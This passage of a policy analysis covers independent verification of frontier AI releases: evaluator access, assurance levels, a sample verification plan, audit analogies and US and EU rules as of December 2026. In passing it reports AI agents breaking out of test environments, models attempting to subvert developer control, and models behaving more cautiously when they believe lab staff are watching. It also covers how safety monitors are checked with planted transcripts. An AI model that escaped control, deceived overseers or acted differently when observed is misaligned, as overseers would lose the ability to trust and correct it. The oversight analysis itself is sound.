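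This conflicts with Apollo's proposal that evaluators publish only their conclusions. That could work for a narrow factual claim, such as whether a lab trained a model on its written reasoning, because an expert with the right records can answer yes or no. Whether a model is likely to escape control depends on many judgements, and two competent evaluators could reach different answers from the same records. If evaluators publish only their conclusions on a claim like that, the public has to trust them much as it previously had to trust the lab.

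Outside evaluators are also short of people and time. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* argues that Apollo, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lack the time and model access for rigorous testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessment is a relatively new field that can complement a lab's internal safety work but not replace it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Eric Syphard of the contractor Booz Allen told Axios that many evaluations still don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary from prompt to prompt.

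If METR's six evaluators each read 50 transcripts a day for 250 working days, they would read 75,000 in a year, or about 0.016 per cent of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched after discovering its fourth incident. Evaluators therefore have to rely on samples and automated tools, and they need enough expertise to know where to look and when a tool is wrong.

### The security cost of letting outsiders in

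Every outsider with access to a lab's secrets gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers systematically probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. It treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

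According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), the organization sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved can see the most sensitive details about unreleased models, and they refer to those models by codename. These precautions reduce the chance of a leak, but they also mean fewer colleagues can check the work.

Remote testing adds risks because the lab may have to send credentials over the internet. Charnock and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised deep access could steal a model's weights, remove its safety controls or insert a hidden fault. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators need to test more than a model's inputs and outputs, and that this makes technical safeguards for remote work essential. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external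 evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to keep some test questions secret from the developer.

Working on site solves part of the problem, since evaluators can use the lab's own computers and leave sensitive files in the building. But they may also overhear conversations or see projects unrelated to their assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators separate rooms, logging what they access and making them wait before they can join a competitor. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. An evaluator bound by a similar rule could be less likely to take secrets to a rival than one of the lab's own engineers, who may be free to move there directly.

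## How much independent verification would a release need?

An outside check can take days or years. METR had 10 business days to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A longer check supports stronger conclusions, but it costs more and may delay the release.

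### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The levels do not rate the model, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
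| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model, with safety classifiers on or off; a few internal documents and written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that take skill to draw out |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of incidents and release decisions; staff from several teams | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
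| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, systems and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything at level 3, plus computer hardware and short-notice inspections of buildings | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

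At levels 1 and 2, auditors look mainly for mistakes and assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. After three weeks of testing, a level 1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A level 2 auditor could add that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and that the company followed its release procedure. Level 3 should satisfy most readers, though not someone who believes the company would take any opportunity to cheat. Level 4 is for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

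Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group might include any company that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. Levels 3 and 4 still needed new technology and might be ready in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

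Some of these authors work for evaluators that would gain business from the proposal. The lead author, Brundage, founded AVERI, an institute that promotes auditing. He writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute is not really trying to become the auditor, though it plans some pilot audits. The levels are still useful, because an auditor who names a level must also disclose what the audit took on trust.

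Fortune (2026) compared level 1 to the outside evaluations that labs already use. METR's test of Mythos 5.1 was shorter than a typical level 1 audit, although METR also saw internal benchmark scores. METR's autumn study of Anthropic lasted 11 weeks and drew on interviews and internal data, as a level 2 audit would. But METR was studying the speed of research and did not repeat the company's safety tests, so the study was not a level 2 audit of a release.

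### What an outside check is for

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three functions of outside assessment, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

- **Confirmation** means checking the lab's own work. Outsiders can repeat a test, examine whether it measures the right thing, or follow the lab's reasoning from results to conclusion. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports mostly did the last of these.
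- **Robustness** means testing the lab's claim by other methods. The UK AI Security Institute did this when it found that Mythos 5 was unusually likely to compromise safety research.
- **Supplementation** means lending the lab skills or staff that it lacks. Dyno Therapeutics did this when it graded a biological design task for Opus 4.8.

Outside partners can improve a lab's evidence by adding to it, without checking any of the lab's claims. A system card could therefore name several partners and still contain no independent verification.

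Even confirmation by outsiders can miss a simple mistake if they choose the wrong method. For example, the grading script in Anthropic's DNA screening test was faulty. A reviewer who read only the test's design would not have seen the fault, and one who followed the company's reasoning would have started from the wrong score. Repeating the test with the same script would have produced the same wrong score. An outsider who wrote a new script or read the original closely would probably have found the fault.

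The Frontier Model Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, and that robustness tests might be worth adding for a model close to one. This is sensible if the lab knows how close the model is. But the strongest models can be too capable for the tests to measure, so a lab may be least sure how close a model is when it matters most.

### Whether the lab followed its own rules

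A lab can follow its safety framework exactly and still release a dangerous model, because the framework may be too weak. Breaking the framework's rules also doesn't necessarily make a release dangerous. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) therefore distinguishes compliance reviews, which assess whether a company did what its framework requires, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and how the company applies it are good enough. Neither kind of review replaces testing what the model does.

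For example, Anthropic reworded its weapons threshold just before it released Opus 4.8. A compliance reviewer would apply the wording in force at release and might find nothing wrong. An adequacy reviewer would ask whether the new wording sets the threshold at the right level. A tester could measure the model's knowledge of biology without considering the wording.

Homewood and colleagues suggest making compliance measurable by turning each promise into specific controls that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. If a company promises to keep its safety argument accurate after release, for example, the controls might require it to name two staff members to monitor the argument, give the on-call engineer a procedure for reporting incidents, and review possible threats every quarter. The reviewer would then test a random sample of the controls. Organisation charts and board minutes can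 show that a control exists on paper, but the reviewer needs interviews, internal messages or system logs to check whether anyone uses it.

In 2025, Anthropic's policy said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions on a model's abilities and safeguards. Because of the word "may", the company would comply whether or not it consulted anyone. Homewood and colleagues recommend stating the conditions that would require a consultation.

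They also suggest pairing an accounting firm with AI specialists, since accountants know how to review compliance but have little experience with frontier models. In their most demanding version, the company is reviewed every 12 months and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. An annual review could show whether a lab generally keeps its promises, but the lab might release several models between reviews.

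### Checking one claim

Suppose a lab is about to release its most capable model and states that "catastrophic risk from this release is low". A verifier would first ask the lab what it means by "low", which version and safeguards it is describing, and how long it expects the claim to hold.

The lab would then break the claim into parts. For misuse, it might say that the model can't replace a scarce weapons expert, or that its safeguards would stop people from using it that way. It would make a separate claim about how well it protects the model's weights from theft. For the danger that a model subverts its own developers, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make:

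- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- The developer would detect any reasoning about it.

Before testing, the verifier and the lab would agree on which results should block release. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording questions, measures and criteria in advance, so that neither side can adjust them after seeing the results. At level 2, the plan might look like this.

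| Step | What the verifier does | What would block release | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run | Repeats 10 of the lab's 50 tests of dangerous abilities, without safeguards, and adds some of its own | The model crosses a threshold that the lab said it had not reached | Abilities that better methods might draw out |
| Sample | Reads staff sessions and training records, and plants known bad transcripts among those the monitor checks | The lab left out a serious incident, or the monitor misses more than an agreed share | Very rare faults, and situations that never came up |
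| Inspect | Compares the tested model and safeguards with those going on sale, and reads incident and approval records | The versions differ in an important way, or the lab skipped a required step | Records and systems that the lab did not disclose |
| Ask | Interviews staff without their managers | Staff describe a suppressed result, and the records support them | Anything staff are afraid to mention |

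The verifier has to choose the 10 tests carefully. If the lab has misreported five of the 50 results, 10 chosen at random have a 69 per cent chance of including at least one of those five. If it has misreported only one, the chance is 20 per cent. The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors more often repeat results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. The verifier could choose five tests for those reasons and five at random, so the lab can't predict the full list.

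The verifier could check how much to trust a clean monitoring record by planting bad transcripts and counting how many the monitor flags. In one Anthropic test, the company's monitor flagged five of seven bad transcripts, which is consistent with a true catch rate of about 36 to 92 per cent. If the verifier planted 60 and the monitor caught 54, the range would narrow to roughly 80 to 95 per cent for faults like the planted ones.

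The verifier should also sample sessions from outside the lab. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the models thought was asking. Models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to AI lab employees. The effects were small on average, but they suggest staff may see slightly better behaviour than customers do.

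Interviews can reveal things that a verifier would not know to look for. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Before the release of Mythos 5, for example, a verifier could have asked staff which training decision they were least sure about. Someone might have mentioned that Anthropic had left out tasks about accepting failure, and the verifier might then have tried an exercise with no permitted solution.

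### Which result should stop a release?

Under the plan in the table, the lab can go ahead unless the verifier finds a problem. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators impose a stricter rule. Developers would have to state and justify the main assumptions behind their tests, such as that the tests cover all the important threats and bring out the model's full ability. Development would stop if the tests showed unacceptable danger or if the developer could not justify the assumptions.

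Barnett and Thiergart think that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well, so their rule could halt much of today's frontier development. The rule is easier to defend for a model that is far ahead of earlier ones, because the tests may not work on it, which makes a verifier's failure to find a problem weak evidence. For a slightly improved model, a lab can rely partly on what happened with the previous one.

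A lab might also refuse to hand over a record. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as established auditing standards allow. Otherwise a lab could avoid a bad finding by withholding the evidence.

A finding can't stop a release unless the lab has agreed to act on it or the law requires the lab to. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

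If nothing blocked the release, the verifier could report that 10 tests gave results similar to the lab's, that the lab had followed its procedures, and that no evidence contradicted the lab's risk estimate. The broader claim that catastrophic risk is low would still depend on the lab's honesty and on guesses about attackers and rare events.

A good report would make those limits clear. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, says it discloses which versions of a model it could test, how long it had, and how any lack of access probably affected its judgement. OpenAI has said the most useful reports specify the claim a test was designed to support.

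### Lessons from aircraft and company accounts

Aircraft manufacturers test their own products under government supervision. Regulators approve new design elements, aircraft go through simulations and flight tests, and companies must report accidents and major incidents. Brundage and colleagues consider scheduled commercial flights in developed countries exceptionally safe compared with other forms of transport. So an industry can do much of its own testing and still be very safe if outside checks work and companies learn from failures.

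Those checks failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The US regulator had gradually handed over so much authority that Boeing certified 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, 39 per cent felt undue pressure from management and 29 per cent feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. In 2020, Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

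The Boeing crashes are a warning about outside checks that depend on insiders. METR also relied heavily on the developer's information when it assessed Mythos 5.1, but unlike Boeing's employees, it did not work for the company it was checking.

In financial audits, outsiders examine a company's confidential accounts and publish an opinion that investors can use, which shows that companies can open sensitive records to inspectors without publishing them. But audits can fail. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before collapsing in an accounting scandal. The United States then created a board to inspect auditors. The board has repeatedly found box-ticking and poor attention to detail, and audits still have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

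Both comparisons have limits. Labs update models far more often than manufacturers redesign aircraft, and a model, unlike an aircraft, may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Airlines and manufacturers also lose business when passengers are afraid to fly, whereas someone harmed by a misused AI model may never have been a customer, so the lab could face less commercial pressure to prevent that harm. Accountants have established ways to judge whether an error is large enough to matter, but AI evaluators have not agreed how much a model must change before it needs a new assessment.

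### The case against checking every release

A level 2 audit takes months, and Anthropic has released several models in less time. A long wait can also make people less safe if the new model behaves better than the one it replaces. If Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 for a three-month audit, its partners would have spent those months using Mythos 5, which behaved much worse in the company's escape simulations.

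Fees are a smaller problem for the largest labs. Eight level 2 audits a year might cost $8 million or more, a small fraction of what Anthropic expects to spend on its evaluation work with Accenture. Smaller developers would find audits harder to afford, because some of the costs are fixed. Audits would also take staff time at every lab, often from people who would otherwise be fixing safety problems.

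Auditors can leak or misuse what they learn. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who found a weakness during a security review and later exploited it to reach customer data at Capital One, a bank. But outside checks can also improve security, as when METR found flaws in Anthropic's internal monitoring.

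The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve with money. If a lab made four releases close together and each needed a team the size of Apollo's for four months, 24 evaluators would have to work at once. That would cover only one kind of risk at one company. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, which would take many more people.

A weak check might be worse than none if it makes people careless. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Customers may assume that any outside check covered everything, much as many people think a financial audit rules out fraud.

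### Matching the check to the change

These objections are strong against a full audit of every release, but much weaker against continuous assessment with a short check before each release. Testing only at release also leaves some risks unexamined. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

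Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as management and safety culture once or twice a year. A major training run, release or serious incident would each prompt a separate review. Automated monitoring would track frequent changes in the model's behaviour or settings. When a model was ready for release, the evaluators would already know the company's systems and could concentrate on what was new.

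Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, suggest that evaluators' access could depend on how much the model has changed. For a minor update, evaluators might only need to send prompts and read the answers. A significant jump in ability could call for limited access to the model's internals and substantial information about how the developer built it. For a step change, evaluators might need full access to both.

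Suppose a lab makes six minor updates and two major releases a year. A three-month audit of each would take one team 24 months. If the team instead spent three months on an annual audit, two weeks on each minor update and two months on each major release, the total would be about 10 months. Customers would wait two weeks instead of three months for a minor update.

The lab should not be the only one to decide which changes are minor. It has a commercial reason to choose the shorter check. A small change in training can also have a large effect on behaviour, as leaving some tasks out of Mythos 5's training probably did. A new training method, weaker safeguards or access to new tools should therefore require a closer look, even if benchmark scores barely change.

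Small changes can also add up. Suppose a model needs a full audit if it scores five points higher than its predecessor on some index of ability. A lab could release three updates, each two points better than the last, without needing an audit. If evaluators instead compared each model with the last one that had a full audit, the third update would be six points ahead and would need one.

Brundage and colleagues would also tie every finding to specific conditions, such as the model version, its safeguards and how customers access it. If one of those changed significantly, the finding would lapse or drop to a lower level until someone checked again. That would reduce false reassurance, because customers could see whether an audit still applied to the model they were using.

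## What do laws and public pledges require?

No US law in force on 5 December 2026 requires an outsider to check a frontier model before its release. The EU requires testing, and several labs have signed a voluntary EU code that also requires outside evaluators, with exceptions.

Rules about releases can require a lab to test a model, publish its findings, let an outsider check its work, or get permission to release it. A law that requires publication can still leave all the testing to the lab.

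### California and New York require publication

California's SB 53, available in full in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. The company chooses its own danger thresholds and tests, but the framework must describe how it sets the thresholds, assesses its models against them and manages risks from internal use.

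By the time it releases a model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The company can comply even if no outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information is sufficient, so the law mostly requires the large labs to keep doing what they already do.

The law makes some promises enforceable. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. The law also prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. But a company can rewrite its framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. The public could therefore learn about a weaker threshold after the release it affected.

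Every three months, large developers normally send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The release reports are public, but these summaries are not. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts the public reports with the EU AI Act, under which similar disclosures go directly to regulators.

In 2025, a California State Assembly committee amended the bill to require annual outside audits from 2030, which would have given the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement.

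New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November. The act doesn't require an outside audit either. According to DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, the Illinois law is the only AI law in the country that requires one.

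These laws can leave out important events and models. Under California's law, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This summer's break-ins from test environments caused no known deaths or injuries, so labs may not have had to report them under that law's definition.

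The threshold of 10^26 operations measures computing power rather than ability. A lab that finds a more efficient way to train could build one of the world's most capable models and stay below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition.

### What Illinois will audit

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Much of the rest of the law closely follows the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

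The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, who needs no licence. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the rule would bar Accenture from auditing Anthropic, with which it has a joint business group.

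The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks and transparency. This is mainly a compliance review, so the auditor does not have to judge the developer's thresholds or rerun its tests.

But the same section bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A thorough auditor could therefore compare a lab's public claims with its private evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's August risk report, while a cautious one might check little more than whether the required documents exist and match the company's procedures. How much outsiders learn will depend on which approach becomes normal.

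Auditors get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything published under the Act. The developer can require them to read the materials on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. The Act does not expressly give auditors a right to interview staff or query a model, but they may be able to argue that the audit requires these.

The audit report must cover any material departures from the requirements, the developer's internal controls, the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It can redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The Act entitles the attorney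 general and the state's emergency management agency only to the redacted version, so they may be no better able than the public to judge the redactions.

The audit is annual and not tied to releases, so a lab could release a model in February 2028 and not receive the audit report until November. A bad report would not by itself take the model off sale. The Illinois General Assembly set the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

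### Europe requires testing and asks for outside evaluators

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Providers must evaluate these models using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing such as red teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

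These duties began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Act's preamble allows for internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". A company can therefore meet the legal duty with its own tests if they are good enough.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) goes further. Companies can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

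Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to testing the models themselves. The Code makes two exceptions:

- **A similar model.** The company can skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if the new model is at least about as safe in that respect as a reference model whose risks the company already understands well.
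- **No available evaluator.** The company can go ahead if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similar models makes sense for minor updates, but it depends on a sound baseline, which Opus 5's card turned out to lack. The exception for a failed search for a qualified evaluator could apply often while such evaluators are scarce.

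A company that signs the Code gives the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and the reasons for releasing it. The company publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Neither the AI Act nor the Code requires the AI Office to approve a release.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, far more than a first violation could cost in any of the three American states.

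Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed break-ins by their agents. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The Act does exempt testing and development before a model goes on the market. But Freedman and Hadfield note that one of the OpenAI models involved was already in public use, which could make it harder for the company to rely on the exemption.

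### Washington relies on cooperation

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instructs federal agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that these partners would receive the model before the general public.

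The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in August the White House had no plans to publish the framework. This limits the framework's value as external assurance, because a customer can't tell what a model had to do to pass.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticises the design because the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside can catch a mistake. The article recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, which do not depend on money from AI developers. Even with that change, the classified test would cover only hacking, not biological weapons or misalignment.

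Google, Microsoft and xAI have separately agreed to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. The tests cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme* (Desmarais, 2026).

The government can still keep a model off the market without a licensing system. In June, it placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Forlini says effectively removed them from sale until Anthropic and the government had strengthened the models' security. But officials used this power case by case, so it does not give the public a regular check on each release.

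The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a pledge. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with Trump on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
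3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports.

On paper, the external auditor has a broader job than the Illinois auditor, who mainly checks compliance. But the external auditor reports to the company's board, and the four layers do not include publication. The accord adds no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

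### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Sponsors from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July, and the bill went to two committees. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to undergo an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation.

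| | Illinois auditor (law) | FRONTIER Act verification organisation (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | A competent third party, without a licence | An organisation licensed by a Commerce Department official |
| Main question | Did the developer comply with the Act and its own framework? | Are the framework, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems |
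| Frequency | Once a year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | The developer and the official at the same time |

Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To apply that standard, a verification organisation would have to estimate the chance of catastrophes that have never happened and weigh that risk against benefits such as faster medical research.

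Each developer would choose its own verification organisation, which might then go easy on a valuable client. To counter this, the bill would make an organisation lose its licence if models it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to carry out. This would give the organisation a strong reason to report problems in writing.

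The bill would let the government intervene, but it would not require permission for each release. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model for up to 45 days under a provisional order, or 90 days under a renewable final one. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

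The bill would also require developers to report more incidents. Any loss of control of a frontier model would count, even if it hurt no one, so the bill would be more likely than California's law to cover break-ins like this summer's.

Freedman and Hadfield support the bill partly because independent verification could help insurers price frontier AI risk. Freedman heads Fathom, an organisation that backs the bill. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, which critics of state regulation may like. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

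Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to comply with the verification requirement after the first organisation with enough capacity received a licence. DLA Piper reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would also license verification organisations, and that Virginia has passed a law ordering a study of them.

### Where a lab's own testing is still enough

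The table shows the position on 5 December 2026. None of these measures requires a lab to get routine permission before a release.

| Measure and status | Testing | Publication | Outside check | Can a lab release on its own testing alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: law, in force | Methods chosen by the lab | Framework and release report | None required | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act: law, from 1 January 2027 | Methods chosen by the lab | Framework | None required | Yes |
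| Illinois SB 315: law, audits from 2028 | Methods chosen by the lab | Framework, release report and redacted audit | Annual compliance audit | Yes, even after audits begin |
| EU AI Act: law, enforceable since August 2026 | Required, to a state-of-the-art standard | Mainly to regulators | Commission may evaluate a model | Yes, if its tests are good enough |
| EU Code of Practice: voluntary | Required of companies that sign | Summaries where necessary | Required, with two exceptions | Only under an exception, if it keeps to the Code |
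| Executive Order 14409: in force, voluntary for labs | Government test of hacking ability | None | Government access for up to 30 days | Yes |
| White House Accord: pledge | Monitoring by the company | None among the four layers | External auditor | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act: bill, not law | Methods chosen by the lab, within federal minimum rules | Framework, release report and redacted audit | Annual audit, plus licensed verification for the largest labs | It could, unless an emergency order applied |
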